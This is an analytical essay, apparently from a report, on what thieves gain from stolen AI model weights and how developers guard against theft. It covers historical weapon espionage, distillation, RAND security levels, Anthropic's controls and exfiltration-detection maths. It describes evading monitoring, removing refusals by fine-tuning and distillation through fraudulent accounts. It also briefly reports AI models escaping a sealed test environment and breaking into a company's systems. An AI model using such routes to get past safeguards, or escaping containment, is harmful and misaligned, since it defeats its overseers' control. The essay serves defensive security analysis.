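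Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, later described a second design that his team had worked on alongside the copy. It was about half the weight and twice as powerful, and the Soviet Union tested it in 1951, two years after the copy. That gap agrees with Holloway's estimate, but it is only a partial check, because Khariton's designers must have learned something from building the copy and might have taken longer without Fuchs.

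The saving was small compared with the importance of the secret because the design was only part of the work. The Soviet Union also needed plutonium, so it had to build reactors and find uranium for them, and it began with very little. Soviet scientists also checked the stolen results by experiment, since the material might have been false. The spies helped mostly by confirming which approaches worked, which spared the project wrong turns.

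### Knowledge that plans leave out

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, at the University of Edinburgh, offered a further explanation in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapon designers and found that much of their skill was tacit. Computer programs could not fully predict how a bomb would behave, so designers had to judge how far a new design could safely depart from one that had worked. Newcomers learned that judgement over years of working beside experienced colleagues.

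Written knowledge was not enough for later countries to build the bomb faster than the first. The United States took about three years from the start of its full programme in 1942. The Soviet Union took four, even with Fuchs's description, and Britain took about five, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the designers retired and nobody designed or tested weapons any longer, the skill could fade, and the world might in part "uninvent" the bomb.

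The comparison is rough, because Britain and the Soviet Union were recovering from the war and had less money, industry and uranium than the United States, and any of these would have slowed them. It still undermines the idea that a stolen description is equivalent to the programme that produced it.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues that the gap between having a weapon's plans and having the weapon has widened. It compares two attempts at imitation. Britain's battleship HMS *Dreadnought* made older warships obsolete in 1906, and Germany had its own version in service by 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers had taken large amounts of data about American aircraft, but China's J-20 did not enter service until 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior to the F-22.

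Gilli and Gilli attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of parts, and a modern one has about 300,000, which all have to work together at high speed and temperature. The knowledge this requires is spread across thousands of engineers and suppliers, and much of it concerns failures that aren't recorded in any drawing. A thief who steals the shape of a turbine blade still has to learn how to cast one that survives inside the engine. China struggled for years to produce a suitable engine for its J-20 fighter, and flew early models with Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli argue that a country needs nearly the same laboratories, factories and experience to copy such a machine as to invent it.

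### Thieves who can use what they take

China may have gained from the theft even though the J-20 has not matched the F-22. A defender wants to know how much later the J-20 would have appeared without the theft, and comparing the two aircraft does not show that. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in California to helping hackers steal data on the F-22 and other American aircraft. Messages in the case predicted that the material would help China catch up quickly. This is weak evidence, because people reporting to their superiors have a reason to boast, but the theft probably saved China some time. China has since moved the J-20 to engines of its own.

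The value of stolen plans depends heavily on who receives them. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped to develop centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Khan took home designs, lists of suppliers and experience of the work. Pakistan gave the project state money and engineers, and was producing bomb-grade uranium by the early to mid 1980s. Khan's network later sold Libya centrifuges and drawings of a bomb. Libya lacked the engineers to use them, and much of the equipment was still in its boxes when the country gave up the programme in 2003.

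Pakistan and Libya had much the same stolen knowledge, but only Pakistan had a working programme that could use it. The Soviet Union was better placed still, because its physicists could understand Fuchs's reports, test them and notice a mistake. Capable thieves tend to gain a shorter head start, since they would have solved the problem anyway, but they also turn nearly all of it into results. A head start of a year or two may still matter to a competitor who is only that far behind.

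Stolen software takes less tacit knowledge to use than stolen hardware designs because the stolen file can be the finished product. A factory with drawings of an engine may still fail to build it, while a working program runs on any suitable computer. The people behind WannaCry, for example, were using EternalBlue within a month of its publication, though they had not found the flaw themselves.

Even so, someone who steals a program does not also get its makers' help. The thief may have to learn how to adapt it to new uses, and cannot count on getting the owner's next version. The comparison with aircraft also fails when software depends on special equipment or on a team that keeps correcting it. Model weights are more like EternalBlue than the drawings of a fighter jet, although they need far more computing power to run and newer models will eventually surpass them.

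## What a thief gains from stolen model weights

The weights of a modern AI model are a long list of numbers. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte per number they fill 2.8 terabytes, and engineers can often halve that with little loss of quality by shrinking each number to half a byte. Either version fits on a pocket-sized drive. The leading American developers don't publish the size of their models, but their files are probably of a similar order of magnitude.

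To use stolen weights, a thief needs inference code, the program that loads the weights and does the calculations in the right order. Free inference code exists for published models. A closed model may have an unusual architecture (the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them), which a thief can't always work out from the weights alone. But a machine that answers users has to hold both the weights and the code, so a thief who copies the weights from it can often copy the code too.

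The thief also needs chips to run the model. A current AI chip has around 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes seven to fourteen chips. That is one or two standard servers, which a criminal group could rent to use the model privately. Competing with the developer would take many thousands of chips, because the thief would have to serve millions of customers.

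Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at the think tank RAND, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. In a 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, before counting staff and infrastructure. Running a model, Nevo said, usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have bought about 16 trillion tokens.

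Running costs have stayed low, even for demanding work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models get through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt cost about $85 with a closed model from Anthropic. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with an open-weight model from DeepSeek. A thief would pay only for the computing, so these prices are a rough upper limit on what an attempt with stolen weights would cost.

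### Using a model without having the file

Most users of a closed model never have a copy of its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, often with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer. The developer runs the model and sends back the answer.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Outsiders were using it the same day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes how a small group on a private Discord channel, including an employee of an Anthropic contractor, guessed the model's web address. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group based its guess on naming patterns exposed in a data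 theft at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The group asked the model only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice.

Anthropic said in a risk report that August that contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that an outside tip alerted the company, which contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. This is very probably the incident the newspapers described, because the month, the model and the vendor connection match, although the newspapers reported a guessed address rather than a misused key.

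Discovery was slow, but the remedy was quick, as when Microsoft cancelled the signing key that Storm-0558 had stolen. The contractors had not taken the weights, so after those 90 minutes they had only the text the model had already written for them. If one of them had copied the weights, Anthropic would have learned of the theft from the same tip but could not have shut off the copy.

### What the owner can no longer control

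Anthropic sold its strongest model of June 2026 under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests, these are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to approved users. The weights are identical, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of the company's risk report.

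Much of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore lies in classifiers, separate programs that inspect traffic and block requests in forbidden areas. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that the system can pass a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5 per cent of sessions. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the weights of Mythos 5 and no reason to install the classifiers.

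Developers build other safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse harmful requests. A stolen copy would keep these refusals, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of the forbidden requests being answered. Nevo and AISI both regard this as easy for anyone who has the weights. AISI did not need fine-tuning with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

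A developer that hosts its model can also see what people do with it. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described criminal and state-backed misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It stopped the activity in every case, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. Some attacks are visible only across many requests that each look harmless, which is one reason Anthropic now keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days. Monitoring misses some misuse, as it did when the Mythos Preview group asked for websites. But a developer cannot monitor a stolen copy, because the requests never reach its machines.

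Hosting also lets a developer correct its own mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Once Anthropic found the error, it could restore the protection and search the old transcripts. Its search flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from people it had asked to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web. A developer cannot restore protections on a stolen copy or search its transcripts.

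### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic shut them down. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) attributes the order to a disputed jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but suspended both models for every customer, Moon (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

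Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, found that the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco could still use the earlier Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency could not.

The withdrawal worked because every request went through machines that Anthropic controlled, and because Anthropic obeys American law. If a thief had already held the weights, the thief could have kept running the model despite the order. Paying customers would still have lost access for 19 days, including those using the models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

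### How quickly stolen weights become ordinary

Stolen weights lose their advantage once anyone can download an equally good model. Open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones, and the time they take to catch up is a rough estimate of how long that advantage lasts, at least for a thief who has no AI laboratory and would otherwise use a free model.

The newest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Raschka (2026), who writes about machine learning. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the release of the weights and the first time a closed model on public sale scored as high on a standard index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had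 grown to 93 days, though the next strong open release will shorten it again.

| Who estimated it | What they compared | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
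| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the best closed models within a year. Epoch AI's May study put the gap in general ability at 8 points on the group's own index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

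The estimates depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be nearer the truth. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model six months older and similar in hacking to one four months older. By that comparison, the open model had caught up most in hacking, the opposite of what Epoch AI's two figures suggest. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than three to ten months.

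All these estimates count from the date a closed model goes on public sale. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a thief copies a model three months before its launch, and open-weight models match it four months after, the thief has weights of that quality seven months before the public does.

### Lasting parity or one harmful use

Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would matter much once the next generation had surpassed it. Nevo replied that it depends on what the thief wants. A country competing for economic and military strength needs to stay near the front, so it would have to keep stealing or learn to build its own models. Even then, Nevo thought one theft might be worth years of progress. That estimate is out of date, because a country with a few servers can now download a model that is only months behind the best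 ones.

Nevo was more worried about someone using a model once "to do something terrible". If tests show that a model can help with such an act, it can help just as much after its developer releases a better one.

Even if a free model will have the same ability in six months, stealing the weights now takes useful time from defenders. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, while people who protect networks have the strongest models and most attackers don't. Suppose a developer gives defenders a new model in January and open-weight models match it in July. Defenders have six months to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. A thief who copies the weights in February leaves them one month, and if nobody notices the theft, defenders will go on planning for July.

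The harm from stolen weights depends on how fast defenders can act. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a free model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, which gave attackers days or weeks to strike. Stolen weights would add little to attacks like these, because the free model is good enough. Epoch AI's measurements place GLM-5.3 level with closed models from well before Mythos 5's launch, so they don't support the view of one writer, at rud.is, that it is as capable as Mythos 5.

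Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case, so an extra six months would help defenders much less than in computer security.

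The argument for waiting also assumes that some developer will eventually release an open-weight model with the dangerous ability. Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed. If such a rule worked worldwide, or if open-weight developers held dangerous models back on their own, free models might never match the stolen one in that ability. The theft could then stay dangerous for much longer than the gap of a few months in the table.

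### Learning from the stolen model

A thief with engineers can use a stolen model to build others through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Rivals already distill models they access through ordinary accounts. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, though not level with them.

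Anthropic counts an attempt to distil its models as successful if the rival collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and its own model improves measurably at coding, hacking or biology. To make this harder, Anthropic shows customers summaries of its models' reasoning, because a rival model would learn much more from the full text. A thief who has the weights can read all of the reasoning and generate as many examples as the available chips allow, and the developer cannot cut off access. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese companies could distil a stolen model into small, cheap ones to get around American limits on chip sales.

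According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

### Weights and training methods

The methods that produce a model are a separate secret from its weights. They include how the developer selects data, how it arranges the calculations, and many small techniques that produce a more capable model with the same chips. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on protecting AI companies against the most capable states, called these methods a "much harder payload to secure" than weights because such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). Sending a 2.8-terabyte file over a gigabit-per-second connection takes more than six hours, while a few lines of code fit in a text message or an employee's memory.

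A stolen training method can also stay useful for longer than stolen weights, which are fixed on the day of the theft, because the thief can use it to improve every model they build afterwards. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's explanation of how it improved on GLM-5.2 in about two months. Z.ai kept the same base model, the result of the first and largest stage of training, and every gain came from the later stages. Someone who stole both a strong base model and the methods for those later stages could keep improving the model without repeating the most expensive part of training.

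A thief needs chips and skilled staff to train a large model with stolen methods. A criminal group with two servers can run stolen weights but can't train such a model, however good its instructions are. A national laboratory or a rival company can, and stolen methods may well be worth more to it than stolen weights, but there is no public measurement of the value of either. Thiergart adds that a thief who knows a company's methods can also sabotage its training more effectively.

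### Models that developers hold back

A thief might steal a model that its developer never meant to release. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Model 2 had not gone through all the tests that Anthropic runs before a launch, so if someone had stolen it, Anthropic would have known less than usual about what the thief could do with it.

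In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold, and had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only.

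A developer that sells access to a model has decided that classifiers, monitoring and account checks reduce the danger enough for strangers to use it, so secrecy is one protection among several. When a developer withholds a model because it considers those safeguards inadequate, the main protection for the public is that outsiders don't have the model. A thief would get the dangerous ability without even those safeguards. The developer would lose little revenue, because it was not selling the model, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

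Keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, either, as Anthropic told Axios in November. In an April 2026 risk update, the company wrote that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other work, so the weights had to be on machines that many employees' programs could reach.

### When the developer publishes the weights itself

An open release is as permanent as a theft. Amodei points out that nobody can withdraw published weights, and AISI writes that the options to monitor users, ban them or improve the safeguards are "lost permanently". Honest users also want this permanence. A hospital or laboratory that downloads a model can run it privately, adapt it, and rely on it for years, because no company can change it or take it away.

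An open release, however, is the developer's choice, so the developer can prepare for it. It can test the model, leave out material it considers too dangerous, and delay publication until others are ready. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That gave outsiders 12 days to try the model while Moonshot could still change its mind about releasing the weights.

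Developers don't always build effective safeguards into their models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

Defenders also get an open model on the same day as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the article responds that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

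Whichever of them is right about open releases, defenders get neither the model nor a warning when the theft is secret. If the thief later published the weights, defenders would have both, but the developer would have had no chance to test the model for release or remove anything from it.

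## How model weights are guarded, and what has been stolen so far

As of December 2025, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented case of someone breaking into a developer's systems and stealing the weights of a closed model, and none has come to light since. RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the strongest models of its time leaked irreversibly. In those cases nobody had to break in, because people who had obtained a copy from the developer passed it on.

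### Leaks by people who had been given a copy

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down. Removing a model from the big hosting sites deters casual users, according to Bengio and colleagues, but determined people can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. That July Meta itself published the weights of an improved version, Llama 2, so the leak deprived it of less than five months of exclusivity.

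In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong, unfamiliar model on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model that an employee of an early customer had leaked. Mistral had made it for a few customers by retraining Llama 2. Mensch did not demand its removal, but publicly suggested that the user might consider crediting Mistral. RAND counts this case only as arguable, presumably because the model was old.

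Neither leaker had to defeat any security, so the main protection would have been to hand out fewer copies. If a developer gives its weights to 500 outsiders, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one leaks them is 39 per cent. RAND's first recommendations to developers include keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them.

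The lack of confirmed break-ins is only mildly reassuring. A victim may not notice an intruder for years, as at SK Telecom, and a developer that discovers a theft may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about a smaller one. There is some evidence against unreported thefts, though. In early 2026 several Chinese companies were still putting millions of questions to American models to learn from them, which they would have had much less reason to do if they already had the weights.

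### Stolen designs and code

Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stole details of how the company designed its technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Managers told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public, because the intruder had not stolen customer data. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024.

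Over about a year from May 2022, the Google engineer Linwei Ding stole thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into a note-taking program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In December 2023 Google noticed some later uploads, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier ones. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

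Thieves also took code repositories from Mistral in May 2026.

Designs and code are harder to guard than weights, partly because they are much smaller. RAND also points out that many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, whereas few people need to read the whole file of weights, even though many use the model. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect.

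### Copying a model by questioning it

Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability by distillation, without accessing the developer's files. RAND includes this kind of copying in its definition of the threat to weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

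Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so its figures deserve some caution. But seven months later, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, made a broader accusation. They said six China-based companies had copied abilities from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

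These campaigns are hard to detect from the volume of data sent out. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes, all 16 million would total 128 gigabytes, about a sixteenth the size of a 2-terabyte file of weights. The data went out over several weeks or months as ordinary answers to apparently ordinary customers. Anthropic can look for accounts that behave alike and close them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks that such direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that a rival who buys other people's conversations with a model is much harder to catch.

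Closing an account prevents further copying but does not recover the answers already collected. This loss is still smaller than the loss of the weights, because the rival gets only a partial imitation and has to supply its own model, chips and engineers.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, for its study of how to protect model weights. It identified 38 distinct ways someone might steal them. An attacker could run malicious code on the developer's machines, use stolen logins, or defeat the system that decides who has permission to do what. Some methods don't use the network, such as getting into a building, tampering with equipment before it is delivered, or bribing or threatening an employee. Others are specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in the specialised software that runs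 models.

The number of routes matters because an attacker needs only one of them. If an attacker tried all 38, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 54 per cent of the time. Halving the chance on a single route would barely change that figure, so the developer would have to improve nearly all of them.

Attackers differ greatly in their ability to use these routes, so RAND defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system at that level would probably stop. It described each kind of attacker with an example operation.

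| Level | Attackers that the system would probably stop | Illustrative operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
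| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

An SL4 operation at the top of its budget would cost about an eighth of the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4. A state that wanted such a model would therefore save a great deal by stealing it, even after several failed attempts.

RAND also listed measures that would reach each level. At SL3, these include an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Most programs that use a model don't need to read its weights, so the developer can keep the weights on a few machines that accept questions and return only answers. A thief who takes over one of those programs can then misuse the model but can't copy it. In 2024, RAND thought that developers could adopt most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, and that no leading developer had done so comprehensively.

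Security still varies widely between developers. Bengio and colleagues report that some have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Private companies also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have.

### What Anthropic protects against

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of its defences. Its strongest models are covered by a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic introduced it with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it.

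Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls on weights. Five of them limit who can get in:

- A second employee has to approve access to weights.
- Staff prove their identity with a physical security key, which a fake login page can't capture.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages can connect to the systems that hold weights.
- People with special cloud privileges have to log in again every hour.
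- Sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, prevents anyone from saving weights to storage outside its perimeter, and separates its networks so that an intruder in one can't easily reach another. It also allows only approved software to run on employees' devices and collects activity records centrally, where automated systems check them for anything unusual.

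Anthropic says ASL-3 does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can ask for temporary access. These attackers still face the ten controls, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the controls would stop them. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 seems to fall a little short of it.

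According to rud.is, the August 2026 risk report lists the same controls and exclusions, but Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which. The report says that no frontier developer can currently stop the attackers it excludes. It predicts that protecting weights will become harder because developers keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because attackers' skills are growing faster than defences now that attackers have better models too.

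According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team decided in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that existing controls were not built for. Between the two reports, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

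Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify one another's identity, and retired old infrastructure. These changes are substantial, but Anthropic, which has published a lot about its security, was still making them in 2026, two years after RAND urged developers to reduce access to weights.

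Anthropic now also has to guard against its own models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. In response, Anthropic moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and set a classifier to detect and block escape attempts and alert a person. A model that escaped might in principle take its own weights with it, which Anthropic's February report treats as a separate danger.

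### The race between copying and detection

The size of the weights file is one of the defender's few natural advantages, because copying several terabytes takes time and creates an unusual amount of traffic. A model that only writes text needs to send much less data. At about four bytes per token, a 10-megabit-per-second connection can carry some 300,000 tokens a second, enough to send 6,000 people answers at 50 tokens a second each. A developer can therefore set a fairly low limit on outbound traffic without hurting its customers, although a service that also sends images or video needs a higher one.

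The limit turns a theft into a race. A file of 2 terabytes contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second and 18.5 days at 10. Suppose that the defender takes an average of m days to notice the copying, and that the chance of noticing in the next hour is the same however long it has already gone on. Mathematicians call this an exponential distribution. The chance that a copy taking t days finishes before anyone notices is then

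e^(−t/m)

where e is about 2.718. With an average of five days to detection, the thief finishes 69 per cent of the time at 100 megabits a second and only 2.5 per cent of the time at 10. Halving the speed squares the chance, so a limit of 50 megabits a second would reduce 69 per cent to 48.

The table also includes defenders who take longer to discover an intruder. The last column uses 286 days, the time between the first copying of OPM's background files and the discovery of the intruder.

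| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Thief finishes, if detection takes 5 days on average | 30 days | 286 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits a second | 4.4 hours | 96% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 44 hours | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| 10 | 18.5 days | 2.5% | 54% | 94% |
| 1 | 185 days | Practically never | 0.2% | 52% |

A limit on transfer speed therefore helps only a developer that watches its traffic. A limit of 10 megabits a second would almost always stop a thief whom the developer noticed within a week, but hardly ever one who could stay as long as OPM's intruder did.

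The formula probably makes the defender look safer than they are, because it assumes that detection is equally likely at every moment. That is unlikely, since an alarm either detects the theft within minutes or misses it for months. If an alarm catches half of all thieves at once and the other half go unnoticed for an average of 286 days, a thief restricted to 10 megabits a second still finishes copying the weights 47 per cent of the time. Researchers have also found that a thief could compress weights much further than developers normally do, which shortens the copying and makes a limit calculated from the full file too generous.

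In another respect, weights are easier to protect than records, because a thief can use records without getting all of them. A thief who loses access after copying 90 per cent of a model's weights probably has nothing that works, since every answer passes through all of the model's layers. Detecting the theft on the last day of copying can therefore prevent nearly all of the loss, whereas OPM had lost two of its three collections long before the last day.

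Network limits don't stop a thief who can plug a drive into the right machine. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals, as it began to build its own.

### Attackers that no developer expects to stop

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states. It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place. They include physical limits on the connections between the machines that hold weights and the outside world, and completely isolated networks for training and research. Another is special hardware that would hold the weights and release only answers, much as a bank card holds a key that never leaves its chip. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, supports the same kind of hardware and calls protecting weights against top-tier attackers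 "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry move to roughly SL4 once models could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. In the second case, Anthropic also wants developers to be able to argue that even the strongest states could not misuse stolen weights.

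Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 by itself. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to maintain adequate protection whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one careful developer paused to improve its defences while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. For theft, this argument is strongest when several developers have equally good models, since a thief who can't get into one company can steal from another. It is much weaker for a developer that is clearly ahead, because its weights are the only ones worth stealing, and whether anybody gets them depends on its own defences.

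Anthropic's timetable for securing its models is tight. In its safety roadmap, it says its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it aims to complete a strong majority of its broad security improvements by July 2027. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built a prototype to test how much isolation would slow its staff, though without matching physical security. It plans to start running some models for users in isolated environments soon.

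### After a theft

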